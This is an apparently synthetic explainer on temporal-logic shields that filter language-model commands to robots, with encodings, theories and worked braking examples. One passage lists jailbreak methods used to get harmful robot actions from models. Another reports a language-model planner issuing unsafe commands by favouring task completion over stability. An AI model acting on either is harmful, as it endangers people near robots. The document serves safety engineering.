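# Reactive synthesis modulo theories as a runtime safety filter for robots driven by language models

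## What the filter is and the ideas it rests on

Reactive synthesis automatically builds a program from rules about how it must behave. The rules are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, and the program follows them however its surroundings act. Synthesis modulo theories extends the technique from true-or-false facts to numbers and other data. One application is a safety filter, which researchers call a *shield*, for robots that take commands from a language model. The shield sits between the model and the robot. It lets a command through if the robot can still follow the rules afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with a different one.

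*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, but no model could reliably load a dishwasher. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running two Google DeepMind models sorted car parts with 96% success on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, in a proof of concept announced in November 2026.

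In *SafeTap* (2026), Rodríguez and Sánchez put a shield on a simulated four-legged robot that follows instructions in everyday language. Their robot is a useful example of where the filter sits.

### From an instruction to a movement

The *planner* is whoever or whatever decides what the robot should do next. It can be a person who says "Gallop forward quickly" when the floor is slippery, or a language model that produces sentences such as "Climb the slope cautiously." Rodríguez and Sánchez tried both. A *translator*, which is a language model followed by a small parser, turns the sentence into a *command* in a fixed format that specifies a gait, a speed, a turning direction and a few other settings. The translator has to produce a command even when the sentence makes no sense as one, so "Let's dance like a kangaroo" still becomes some gait at some speed.

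The shield then reads the command and the latest sensor data. Because the terrain is slippery, it changes the gallop to a trot at moderate speed. Finally, the motor controller computes how the legs must move to produce that trot. One pass through this loop is a *control step*. The simulated robot's loop runs at 50 Hz, so each control step lasts 20 milliseconds.

There are two reasons to separate commands from joint movement. In tests that predate the November results, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The shield also needs the separation because it can only check a command whose parts it can read. A vision-language-action model, the type that Parada (2026) introduced for Google DeepMind in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, turns camera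 images and words into movement. Rodríguez and Sánchez think such a model could use the same kind of shield, but only if it exposes a discrete and interpretable set of actions.

*Robot-Use Agents* observes that language-model agents are slow between commands. A floor can go from dry to wet during the wait, and a check at every control step catches that change, which a check only on each new instruction would miss.

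### Why training is not enough

The filter would be unnecessary if a language model learned the robot's limits perfectly. Rodríguez and Sánchez argue that this will not happen by itself, because training optimizes for plausible language and not for what a body can physically do. That argument will probably weaken as models get more practice with robots, but other arguments for the filter are less likely to.

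The safety of a command often depends on something outside the words. "Trot faster" is harmless on a dry floor but may cause a fall on a wet one, and the sensor reading that shows whether the floor is wet can arrive after the model has answered. A planner with a goal also tends to push against the limits. When Rodríguez and Sánchez replaced the human operator with a language model and gave it no feedback, more unsafe commands reached an unshielded robot. They attributed this to the model sometimes favouring task completion over stability.

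People can also make a robot misbehave deliberately, because a crafted instruction can get a harmful action out of a model that nobody has tampered with. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) lists three methods from earlier work: giving the robot a new role to play, exploiting the gap between what it says and what it does, and rewording a harmful request until it sounds ordinary. Training helps against these attacks. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of the attempts in a new robotics benchmark. 凤凰网 gives 82% for the earlier baseline, so this is a large improvement, but one attempt in 200 still succeeded.

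Small failure rates also add up quickly in a control loop. At 50 Hz a robot receives 180,000 commands an hour, so a model that broke a speed limit once in 100,000 commands would break it nearly twice an hour. A shield's guarantee covers every possible sequence of commands, including hostile ones, provided that the sensor readings are accurate and the surroundings behave as the rules assume.

### Rules over time

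The first step in writing the rules is to divide the variables into *environment variables*, whose values the shield cannot choose, and *system variables*, whose values it can. Environment variables include the terrain, slope and battery level, while system variables include the gait and speed. If the terrain is icy, for example, the shield can't change that, but it can slow the robot down.

The rules are formulas of *linear temporal logic* (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a *trace*, an infinite sequence that records which basic statements hold at each control step. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses "the robot is within wifi range" as a basic statement. LTL joins basic statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and adds operators for time.

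| Operator | When it holds at a given control step | A rule for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| next A | A holds one step later | always (jump → next not jump): no two jumps in a row |
| A until B | B holds now or at some later step, and A holds at every step before that | crouch until the overhang is behind the robot |
| eventually A | A holds now or at some later step | the robot switches to a walk at some point |
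| always A | A holds now and at every later step | the robot stays within wifi range |

"Next" and "until" are enough to define "eventually" and "always". "Eventually A" is shorthand for "true until A", and "always A" for "not eventually not A". The operators can also be nested. "Always eventually at the charger" means that the robot must keep returning to the charger, while "eventually always at the charger" means that it can move around at first but must at some point stay there for good. Tumova and colleagues use the first pattern for patrols and the second for behaviour that has to settle down.

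Shields treat safety rules and liveness rules very differently. Every violation of a *safety rule* can be detected after finitely many steps. For example, if the rule is "always, if the terrain is slippery, the speed is at most 3", a robot that moves at speed 5 on slippery ground breaks it at that step, and nothing the robot does later can repair this. A *liveness rule* requires something to happen eventually, for example that the robot return to a walk after a disturbance. No finite recording can prove a violation, because the robot might still walk after the recording ends. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety rule. If the robot must "walk within 50 control steps of a disturbance", an observer can tell that it has failed once those steps have passed, which takes one second on this robot.

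### Synthesis as a game

The standard way to build a machine that keeps such rules however the terrain changes is to treat the problem as a game between two players. In each control step, the environment moves first and picks values for its variables, such as "slippery, slope 6". The system then picks values for its own, such as "walk, speed 2". The game never ends, and the system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the rules. A strategy for the system is a finite-state machine that computes the system's move and its own next state from its current state and the environment's move. *Synthesis* is the task of computing a strategy that wins against every environment.

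The rules are *realizable* when such a strategy exists. The slippery-ground rule is realizable because a robot that never exceeds speed 3 follows it on any terrain. Adding the rule "always keep the speed at 5 or more" makes the pair unrealizable, because the robot cannot follow both rules once the floor becomes slippery. Designers can recover realizability by assuming limits on how the environment behaves. Rodríguez and Sánchez, for instance, assume that the slope changes by at most two levels from one control step to the next. The guarantee no longer applies on ground that violates such an assumption.

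For safety rules, the solution of the game is the *winning region*, which consists of all the situations from which the system can still keep the rules forever, together with the moves that stay within those situations. Suppose the robot has speed levels from 0 to 15, must not exceed 3 on slippery ground, and can slow by at most four levels in one control step. A command for speed 9 on dry ground breaks no rule in the current step, but if the floor turns slippery in the next step, the robot can slow only to 5 and will exceed the limit. From speed 7 it can slow to 3 in time. The winning region therefore contains the situations in which the robot's last speed was 7 or lower, and a command for speed 9 leads out of it even on dry ground. A filter that checked each command only against the rules for the current step would allow that command.

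A *shield* is a machine that holds the robot inside the winning region while somebody else does the steering. It differs from an ordinary strategy in having one more input, since it reads the planner's command as well as the sensor values. Rodríguez and Sánchez define it as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on both its state and its current input. With Q for the machine's states, A for the possible commands and E for the possible sensor values, it has a starting state and two functions:

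- δ : Q × A × E → Q, which gives the next state;
- λ : Q × A × E → A, which gives the command that the robot will execute.

When the proposed command is safe, λ returns it unchanged. The states serve as memory, which is necessary for rules such as "If slipping persists for several steps, stop", because a single sensor reading cannot show how long the robot has been slipping.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) requires a shield to have two properties. *Correctness* means that the design and the shield together satisfy the rules, even if the design alone sometimes does not. *Minimum interference* means that the shield departs from the design's output only when it must, and then as little as possible. Correctness alone is not enough, because a shield could satisfy many safety rules by making the robot stand still forever. The paper's example is a traffic-light controller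 with a rule that both roads must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield that always showed red to everyone would satisfy that rule, but a shield with minimum interference turns the lights red when the vehicle approaches and otherwise changes the controller's output only if it would break another rule.

They also explain why older methods of enforcing rules on a program do not work for reactive systems. Some of those methods halt the program at the first violation, and others hold back its actions until they are proved harmless. A reactive system can do neither, because it has to produce an output at every step without knowing what comes next. The same is true of a galloping robot, which cannot pause mid-stride while a monitor checks its next action.

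Bloem and colleagues favor synthesizing a shield over synthesizing the whole controller because a complete specification can be as hard to write as the design itself, whereas a shield needs only the few rules that matter most. Rodríguez and Sánchez make a similar argument against replacing a robot's language model with a fully synthesized controller. Such a controller would need a model of terrain, foot contact and disturbances, and it would be overly cautious, rely on a drastically simplified description of the world, or be too large to compute. Rodríguez and Sánchez also leave efficient routes and task completion to the planner, because these are hard to express as temporal rules alone. The shield doesn't help with either, so a robot may obey every rule and still never finish its task.

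### Rules about numbers

Plain LTL has only true/false statements, which is awkward for a robot whose limits are mostly numerical. A speed level from 0 to 15 fits into four bits, so "speed is at most 3" becomes "the top two bits are both 0", which is still readable. A rule that compares the sum of two readings with a third is much harder to read in this form, and real numbers in general cannot be encoded exactly in finitely many bits. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) identified the restriction to true/false inputs and outputs as the main obstacle to using shields in many real systems.

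The remedy uses the notion of a *theory* from logic, which is a kind of data together with the constants, operations and comparisons that apply to it. The choice of theory affects what a rule means. With integers, speed + 1 is always greater than speed. With *bitvectors*, which are words with a fixed number of bits, arithmetic wraps around. In four bits, 15 + 1 = 0, so a command to accelerate by one level from the top speed of 15 becomes a command to stop.

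*LTL modulo theories* keeps the temporal operators of LTL but replaces its basic statements with *literals*, which are comparisons in the chosen theory or their negations. "Always, if the slope is greater than 8, the gait is not a gallop" is a formula of this logic. In each control step, the current values make every literal true or false, and "always", "next" and the other temporal operators then work as they do in LTL.

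A *satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver* is a program that takes a set of conditions in a theory and either finds values that meet them all or establishes that none exist. It might return a walk at speed 2 for the conditions "speed at most 3, gait not a gallop", but it would report that "speed at most 3, speed greater than 10" is a conflict. A shield can use the values the solver finds to build a replacement command.

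The richer logic makes the game harder to solve. If an obstacle's distance is a real number, the environment has infinitely many possible moves at each step, and it is no longer obvious that any algorithm can determine whether the rules are realizable.

### How the pieces came together

Alonzo Church posed the problem of deriving a correct system from a logical specification, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner formulated it in temporal logic in 1989. Their version requires a full specification of the system. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues avoided this requirement with the shield, which they designed for hardware circuits. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, where the untrusted component was a learned policy. In 2019, Wu and colleagues built shields for real-valued signals by computing in advance which comparisons between signals can hold at the same time.

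Rodríguez and Sánchez also answered the general question about infinite games, in 2023. They replaced each literal with a fresh true/false variable and added a formula recording how the literals depend on one another, for example that a speed cannot be both at most 3 and greater than 10. The result, a *Boolean abstraction*, is realizable exactly when the original rules are, and existing LTL tools can process it. The construction works for any theory in which an algorithm can decide statements of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, ...". At the AAAI conference in 2025, Rodríguez and colleagues turned this into a method for computing shields, aimed at controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Rodríguez and Sánchez then applied it to a robot that follows language in the SafeTap paper, at the KR conference in 2026. They chose bitvectors as the theory. A word of fixed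 length has only finitely many values, so decidability is guaranteed, and the benefit of using the theory is that an engineer can still read the rules.

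## Encoding commands and choosing the theory

A shield can only check values that it can read, so the designer starts by defining the interface, which specifies the parts of a command and of a sensor reading. In SafeTap, Rodríguez and Sánchez pack each command into a 17-bit word and each set of sensor readings into a 20-bit word.

| Word | Field | Bits | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | current foot-contact pattern | 4 | one bit per foot, 1 if it is on the ground |
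| Command | next foot-contact pattern | 4 | as above |
| Command | gait | 2 | walk, trot, pace, gallop |
| Command | speed | 4 | 0–15 |
| Command | turn | 1 | left, right |
| Command | crouch | 1 | no, yes |
| Command | jump | 1 | no, yes |
| Sensors | terrain | 2 | flat, rocky, slippery, soft |
| Sensors | slope | 5 | 0–31 |
| Sensors | obstacle proximity | 4 | 0–15 |
| Sensors | wind | 4 | 0–15 |
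| Sensors | battery | 4 | 0–15 |
| Sensors | external disturbance | 1 | no, yes |

This gives 131,072 possible commands and 1,048,576 possible sensor words. Together they make 2^37 combinations in each control step, or about 137 billion.

### Where the foot patterns come from

The foot-contact patterns come from *SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which was designed to let a language model control a four-legged robot in more detail than a list of gaits allows. Language models at the time handled joint angles and motor torques poorly, so *SayTap* has GPT-4 specify when each foot touches the ground, which largely determines how a legged robot moves. GPT-4 writes this timing as a grid of 0s and 1s, with one row per foot and one column per control step. A neural network then reads the grid five columns at a time, together with the desired speed and the robot's joint readings, and outputs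 target positions for the 12 joints.

The choice of interface strongly affected how well GPT-4 translated instructions. Tang and colleagues gave it 25 instructions, five times each, and compared the grid with a choice among five named gaits and with the parameters of a sine wave for each foot. The grid was about 50% more accurate. The named gaits worked for most basic instructions but failed on all five unusual ones, such as walking on three legs. The sine waves did worst, even though they could describe nearly all the movements. So an interface that is convenient for the shield may still be a bad one for the translator.

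Rodríguez and Sánchez keep only two columns of the grid, the current pattern and the next one. These take eight bits, while a full cycle of 24 columns would take 96. As a result, a single command no longer shows how long each foot stays on the ground.

The layout has other limits. The one-bit turn field can encode left or right, but not straight ahead. The speed levels, read as unsigned numbers, leave out reverse, whereas SayTap had five speeds from −1 to 1 metre per second. The encoding also allows commands that make no physical sense, such as a crouch and a jump together, so either the parser or a rule has to exclude them.

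The slope field, by contrast, has five bits and allows values up to 31, although the slopes in the simulation only go up to 15. Unless an assumption rules out the higher values, the shield must also handle them, and it may override commands that would have been safe on every slope the robot can actually meet.

### From a sentence to a well-formed command

The translator's language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiments) receives the sentence with a description of the layout, the allowed values of each field and a few worked examples. It returns a value for each field. The parser, a short Python program, checks the fields and packs them into 17 bits. For "Trot slowly and turn left", the field values might be the patterns 1001 and 0110 (the two diagonal pairs of feet), the code for a trot, speed 3, a left turn, and 0 for both crouch and jump.

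The parser is necessary because a language model can return an answer of the wrong shape. When Tang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a trot with moments in which all four feet are in the air, one of its answers added a fifth row, all zeros, to a grid that should have had four. The parser is an ordinary program that gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer can test it thoroughly and be sure that nothing malformed gets past it.

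The program also needs a rule for values that do not fit in four bits. Suppose the language model answers with speed 20, which is 10100 in binary. If the program keeps the lowest four bits, the speed becomes 4. If it replaces the value with the nearest allowed one, the speed becomes 15. It could also reject the answer and repeat the previous command. All three options produce a well-formed word, but the robot moves differently under each.

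*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *constrained decoding*, another way to get well-formed answers. Before the language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer, and the decoder blocks the rest. A program does most of this work in advance by building an index of the permitted tokens once for each format, so the check adds almost no time to each step.

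Both methods guarantee only the form of a command. Rodríguez and Sánchez tested their translator with odd instructions such as "Show us how nervous you are", in 160 runs of 1,000 control steps, and found no invalid command. Every code in every field of their layout has a meaning, so any 17 bits count as a valid command, and the result confirms only that the parser works. A well-formed command can still be the wrong one for the instruction. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that small language models still make errors of meaning after errors of form disappear.

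### Policies without readable fields

Some robot policies have no fields like these. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between humanoids in which a language layer steers a learned controller and end-to-end systems such as SENTINEL, which maps language and sensor data about the robot's own body directly to joint actions. In an end-to-end system, no variable holds the gait, so the rule "no gallop on steep slopes" has nothing to refer to.

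A system with two layers may have the same problem. In LeVERB, which the survey also covers, the upper layer passes the controller *latent* "verbs", which are lists of numbers whose meaning the system learned in training. An engineer cannot write a speed limit over them without first finding out how they encode speed.

Robot arms often work with raw movements too. The policy in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) outputs short batches of movements. Each movement is six real numbers for the change in the gripper's position and orientation, plus a gripper command. The policy's safety filter encloses the gripper and every object in an ellipsoid, and changes each movement only as much as needed to keep the gripper's ellipsoid clear of the obstacles. If no movement can do this, the robot makes an emergency stop.

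*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) uses five ellipsoids to cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. In simulations with moving hazards, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%, a large improvement but still far from a guarantee of safety.

A designer can put a temporal-logic shield on a policy of this kind in two ways. The first is to add a layer of readable commands above the movements, as SayTap does for legs. The second is to compute readable quantities from the movements, such as the gripper's speed, and write the rules about those. The second way usually requires real numbers, which affects the choice of theory.

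### Booleans, bitvectors, integers and reals

After defining the fields, the designer has to choose a data type for each one. A speed field could be four separate true/false values, a 4-bit word, an integer from 0 to 15 or a real number in metres per second.

With *Booleans*, the engineer has to encode every number bit by bit, which soon makes rules about sums unreadable. But existing LTL tools accept Booleans directly, which makes Booleans suitable for a robot whose fields are mostly switches such as "crouch" and "jump".

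If every value gets its own state, the number of states quickly becomes a problem. *Research Vision* (Fishell, Rodríguez and Santolucito, 2025) considers a game in which two cops chase a robber on a 10 by 10 grid. Each of the three players can stand on any of the 100 squares, so the game has 1,000,000 states. According to the paper, this is far more than the LTL synthesis tools of the time could handle.

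A theory helps because most rules do not depend on exact values. For example, a rule that limits speed to 3 on slippery ground depends only on whether the ground is slippery and whether the speed is at most 3. These two facts divide the 137 billion combinations of commands and sensor readings into four groups. A synthesis tool that works with literals can reason about the four groups and leave the individual values to an SMT solver.

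*Bitvectors* combine arithmetic with operations on single bits. The engineer can extract the speed bits from the 17-bit command and compare their value with 3, or combine two words bit by bit. Suppose at least one foot must stay on the ground while the robot changes from one contact pattern to the next. The bitwise "and" of two words has a 1 wherever both words have a 1, so the rule is "current and next ≠ 0000". A change from 1110 to 1011 gives 1010 and is allowed. The trot's change from 1001 to 0110 gives 0000 and breaks the rule. In integer arithmetic, the same rule would need a separate variable for each foot.

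The engineer also has to choose whether to read a word as an *unsigned* or a *signed* number. The five bits 11110 stand for 30 when unsigned but −2 in two's complement, the usual signed encoding, where the top bit marks negative numbers. Telling uphill from downhill requires the signed reading, because the unsigned one would turn a gentle descent into an extremely steep climb.

*Linear integer arithmetic* has addition, subtraction, comparison and multiplication by constants. Its numbers have no upper limit, so nothing wraps around, but the engineer must add the robot's actual limits as separate rules. It suits quantities with no natural word length, such as the number of people nearby. The theory excludes multiplication of two variables because no algorithm can decide all statements about integers that include it.

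*Real arithmetic* is the natural choice for distances, angles and speeds. Unlike integer arithmetic, it stays decidable when variables are multiplied together. Rules can therefore cover stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed: v² ≤ 2·b·d, where v is the speed, b the robot's braking deceleration and d the distance to the obstacle.

Real numbers also make it easy to define the replacement that is closest to the original command. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated wheeled robot that steers around obstacles. When the robot's learned policy proposes an unsafe action, an optimizer looks for a safe one with nearly the same turning speed. For a policy that could not see the obstacles, the success rate was 69% with this method and 47% with a shield that returned any safe action. For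 policies that already worked well, the gain was at most two percentage points. The search takes time while the robot is moving, which Kim and colleagues list as an open problem.

A robot may also need both integers and real numbers, for instance to represent numbered gears and a continuous speed. Boigelot, Jodogne and Wolper show in *An Effective Decision Procedure for Linear Arithmetic with Integer and Real Variables* that an algorithm based on finite automata can decide linear statements that mix the two.

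### When an algorithm can decide realizability

The theory should also let an algorithm determine whether the rules are realizable. *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2023) introduced a Boolean abstraction that makes this possible for every theory with a decidable *exists-forall fragment*, the set of statements of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, ...".

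Statements of this form come up because the environment moves first. Suppose the environment picks x, the system picks y, and the rules contain the literals "y > 1" and "y < x". After the environment's move, the system can make some combinations of the literals true and not others. To describe the game completely, an algorithm has to find out which sets of options the environment can leave open. One such question is whether there is an x for which the system can make "y > 1" true on its own but never together with "y < x". Written out, this is:

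there are x and y with y > 1 and y ≥ x, such that for all z, it is not the case that z > 1 and z < x.

Over the integers, x = 2 and y = 2 answer the question with yes, because no integer lies strictly between 1 and 2.

Linear integer arithmetic and real arithmetic both meet the condition. Each literal in a rule must compare values from the same control step, because comparing values from different steps makes the problem undecidable in general.

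Fixed-width bitvectors meet the condition because an algorithm can try every value. A question about one SafeTap command and one sensor word involves at most 2^37 pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs per second would finish in under two and a half minutes. SMT solvers are usually much faster because they reason about the formula instead of trying the values one by one.

### What the choice costs

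Decidable problems can still be very expensive, and the worst-case results for the individual theories look discouraging:

- **Bitvectors.** Jonáš and Strejček (2016), in *On the Complexity of the Quantified Bit-Vector Arithmetic with Binary Encoding*, show that the cost depends on how the formula records the width of its words. If a word of a million bits makes the formula a million symbols longer, an algorithm needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. If the formula just contains the number 1,000,000, the problem belongs to a class between nondeterministic exponential time and exponential memory. For words of 17 and 20 bits, the difference hardly matters.
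- **Linear integers.** Haase (2014), in *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy*, places the exists-forall fragment at the first level of a hierarchy that starts at nondeterministic exponential time.
- **Reals.** Exponential time is enough for formulas with a fixed number of switches between "there is" and "for all", according to a result that *Orbit-finite linear programming* (2023) uses.

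*An Instantiation-Based Approach for Solving Quantified Linear Arithmetic* (2015) presents procedures for linear formulas with one such switch, over the integers and over the reals, and notes that methods of this type typically finish much faster in practice than theory predicts.

Solving the LTL synthesis game adds to the computing time. In the worst case it takes doubly exponential time whatever the theory, and the translation into true/false rules can take just as long. With n literals, a naive translation has to consider 2^(2^n) cases, which is 256 for three literals and about 18 billion billion for six. Better algorithms skip nearly all of these cases, but the number of literals still affects computing time much more than the choice between integers and reals.

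The 2023 paper by Rodríguez and Sánchez directly compares integers and reals on artificial rules with two variables. With three literals, the translation took 0.63 seconds over the integers and 0.90 seconds over the reals. With six literals, it took 679 and 723 seconds. The choice of theory changed the time by at most a factor of 1.5, while adding three literals multiplied it by roughly a thousand.

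An engineer can therefore save more time by reusing thresholds than by switching theories. Two rules that both contain "speed at most 3" share one literal. If one of them needlessly uses "speed at most 4" instead, the tool has to handle two literals.

### How the theory changes the answer

The choice of theory can also decide whether a shield exists at all. Rodríguez and Sánchez give an example with two rules, where the environment chooses x in each step and the system then chooses y:

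- always, if x is below 2, y must exceed 1 in the next step;
- always, if x is at least 2, y must be below x.

Over the integers, the environment can win in two moves. It first plays x = 0, which forces the system to choose a y above 1 in the next step. In that step, the environment plays x = 2, which requires y to be below 2. No integer meets both conditions, so the rules are unrealizable. Over the reals, the system can win by playing y = 1.5 in every step, because 1.5 is above 1 and is below x whenever x is at least 2.

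The same thing can happen to a robot with coarse speed levels. SayTap's fastest two speeds are 0.5 and 1 metre per second. If a robot had to move faster than 0.5 to keep its balance and slower than 1 because of soft ground, none of SayTap's five speeds would work, although 0.75 would. When a tool reports that such rules are unrealizable, the cause may be the spacing of the levels rather than a conflict between the rules.

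Checking the rules over the reals and then rounding the result does not solve this. In the example with x and y, rounding 1.5 down to 1 breaks the first rule, and rounding it up to 2 breaks the second rule when x is 2. The tool would certify a shield whose commands the robot cannot carry out. The theory should therefore contain only the values the motor controller accepts.

The engineer can fix this in two simple ways. One is to add a bit to the field so that it counts in half-levels. The value 1.5 then becomes the whole number 3, and the rules are realizable. The other is to check whether the strict limit is necessary. If the second rule only requires y to be at most x, the system can always play y = 2, over the integers as well as the reals.

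Kim and colleagues measured how the fineness of a grid affects a shield. One of their rules prevents loops by forbidding the robot to repeat a recent action in the same place. They divide the range of real-valued actions into cells and count two actions as the same if they fall in the same cell. With a memory of 100 moves and three cells, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With five cells this happened in 30 episodes, and with 30 cells in none. A formal check still showed that the version with 30 cells was unrealizable, so the shield could run out of permitted actions in situations that the 500 episodes had not reached.

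### Arithmetic that wraps around

Bitvectors match the way a digital controller stores numbers, but their arithmetic can give results an engineer doesn't expect. Suppose the robot computes its distance to an obstacle by subtracting its own position from the obstacle's, in unsigned 4-bit words. If the obstacle is at position 3 and the robot has overshot it to position 5, the difference should be −2. Unsigned words have no negative values, so the result wraps around to −2 + 16 = 14. The shield therefore uses a distance of 14, the speed limit in the rule "if the distance is below 4, the speed is at most 2" doesn't apply, and the shield lets a fast command through.

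No proof would reveal this mistake, because the shield enforces exactly the rule the engineer wrote. SafeTap avoids this case because its sensor word already contains the obstacle's proximity, so the shield does not have to subtract anything.

Its assumption that the slope changes by at most two levels per control step needs more care, because Rodríguez and Sánchez express it with subtraction and comparison. If an engineer wrote it as "new slope − old slope ≤ 2" in unsigned 5-bit words, a drop from 6 to 5 would give 31, so normal ground would violate the assumption and the guarantee would lapse. A jump from 31 to 0 would give 1 and count as a small change.

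Wraparound can also make an impossible requirement look possible. In another of their examples, y must equal x + 1 whenever the top bit of x is 1. With 4-bit words, the rule is realizable because x = 15 gives y = 0. Over the integers, with y limited to 15, no value of y would satisfy the rule when x = 15, and the tool would report the problem. If the top bit of x signals a hazard and y is the strength of the robot's response, the 4-bit version would leave the robot not responding to the strongest signal.

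Programs in C have the same weakness, and the standard remedies also work for shields. The first is to compare the two numbers before subtracting, so that the program never performs an operation that would wrap. *INT30-C. Ensure that unsigned integer operations do not wrap*, a coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends this test. The obstacle rule becomes "if the robot's position is at or past the obstacle's, or the difference is below 4, the speed is at most 2". For the slope, the engineer subtracts the smaller value from the larger one.

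The second remedy is to widen the word. With five bits, 3 − 5 gives 11110, which is −2 as a signed number. The comparison must also be signed, because in an unsigned comparison the same bits mean 30 and the problem returns. The extra bit must be added before the subtraction, since adding it to the finished result, 14, changes nothing. SEI gives a similar warning for C, where a supposedly wider type can have the same width on some machines. Products need more bits than sums. For example, 15 × 15 is 225, which takes eight bits.

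The third remedy is *saturation*, which stops a result at the end of its range. The engineer defines the distance as the difference if the obstacle is ahead, and as 0 otherwise. A robot that has overshot the obstacle is then treated as touching it, so the speed limit applies. Saturation discards how far the robot has overshot, but the speed limit doesn't depend on that.

### Choosing a theory

The best way to choose a theory is to consider first the kind of value the robot's controller accepts, then the operations the rules need. For SafeTap, bitvectors fit both.

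| Theory | Good choice for | Is realizability decidable? | Cost | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booleans | switches and a few named modes | yes | formulas grow with every comparison or sum of numbers | rules that nobody can read |
| Bitvectors | short fields in a digital command, and rules about single bits | yes | exponential in the word width at worst, moderate for short words | wraparound, and mixing signed and unsigned readings |
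| Linear integers | counts and levels without a natural word length | yes, if each literal stays within one control step | exponential or worse for each solver query in the worst case, often much less | missing values between levels, and limits that need their own rules |
| Reals | distances, angles, speeds and stopping distances | yes, if each literal stays within one control step | exponential for each solver query in the worst case, and possibly slow replacements at run time | values that the robot cannot execute |
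| Linear integers and reals together | numbered modes combined with continuous quantities | yes, if each literal stays within one control step | needs a procedure that handles both kinds of number | gaps between levels in the integer fields |

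## Writing the rules and checking that they can be kept

Once the engineer has chosen the fields and the theory, they can write the rules. Rodríguez and Sánchez give seven example rules for their robot. Five restrict the system and two describe the environment.

| Kind of rule | Examples from SafeTap | What the shield has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the current command | on slippery ground the speed is at most 3; on slopes above 8 the robot does not gallop; with the battery below 2 it does not jump | nothing |
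| Rule with memory | after a speed above 10, the speed falls to 5 or less | the last command |
| Liveness rule | after a disturbance, the robot eventually walks | whether a walk is still due |
| Environment assumption | the slope changes by at most two levels per control step; an obstacle reading of 1 stays at 1 or becomes 0 | the last sensor reading |

The cooldown rule in the second row is a safety rule if the speed has to fall in the *next* step, but a liveness rule if that operator is replaced with *eventually*. The paper's introduction suggests a liveness rule: "High speed must eventually be followed by stabilization."

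Rules can also combine to impose a limit that none of them contains. Suppose the cooldown rule uses "next" and the robot can slow by at most four levels per control step. A robot at speed 11 could then only slow to 7, which is too fast, so the shield keeps its speed at 10 or below.

Before running any tool, the engineer can look for one fixed command that satisfies every rule. For SafeTap's five system rules, a walk at speed 2 without a jump satisfies all five. It is slow enough for slippery ground, it is neither a gallop nor a jump, it counts as walking after a disturbance, and it never triggers the cooldown. The five rules are therefore realizable together, whatever the environment does.

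The slope assumption matters when the robot needs time to change what it is doing. Suppose a gallop has to last at least two control steps. If the robot starts one at slope 7, the slope may rise to 9 in the next step, and galloping is forbidden at 9. The shield therefore blocks new gallops above slope 6. Without the assumption, the slope could jump from 0 to 31 in one step, and the shield would have to forbid galloping altogether. The rules would still be realizable, but the robot would be much less useful.

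Assumptions also have to match the robot's environment. In the SafeTap simulator, the slope changes by at most two levels per step, which matches the assumption in the rule. The obstacle reading can also change by two levels, so it could go from 1 to 3, which the obstacle assumption seems to rule out.

### Turning "eventually" into a deadline

A shield that overrides only when it must can fail to enforce the rule "always, if there is a disturbance, the robot eventually walks". No single command breaks this rule, so the shield would never override, even if the planner kept commanding a gallop forever after a disturbance.

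A synthesis tool can work around this by building a strategy that switches to a walk at some point. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the timing depends on the strategy the tool builds, and the engineer probably cares whether the robot recovers within a second or within an hour.

A deadline in a rule determines when the shield must intervene. Under the rule "walk within 50 control steps of a disturbance", the shield counts the steps since the disturbance. It can accept the planner's gait for most of that time, but it forces a walk at the last step that meets the deadline. If the robot must trot before it can go from a gallop to a walk, the winning region accounts for this and the shield forces the trot a little earlier.

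The counter has about 50 values, so in the worst case the shield needs about 50 times as many states. One counter is enough for several disturbances in a row, because one step of walking satisfies the rule for all of them and the shield only has to track the oldest. This also means that a robot can comply by walking for a single step and then galloping again. If the engineer wants a real recovery, the rule should require something like 25 consecutive steps of walking, beginning before the deadline.

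Assumptions benefit from the same treatment, because an engineer can compare "the disturbance ends within 20 steps" with recorded data.

### A braking rule, computed backwards

Deadlines and memory both require the shield to account for future steps, and a braking rule shows how the calculation works. Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall. In each control step it chooses a new speed, which cannot be negative and must be within 2 of the old speed. The distance to the wall then falls by the new speed. The rule is that the distance must never go below 0.

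The robot is at distance 10 from the wall with speed 4, and the planner proposes speed 6. This leaves a distance of 4, so a filter that checks only one step ahead would accept it. But the robot can slow only from 6 to 4 in the next step, which uses up the remaining distance. In the step after that it can slow only to 2, so it hits the wall.

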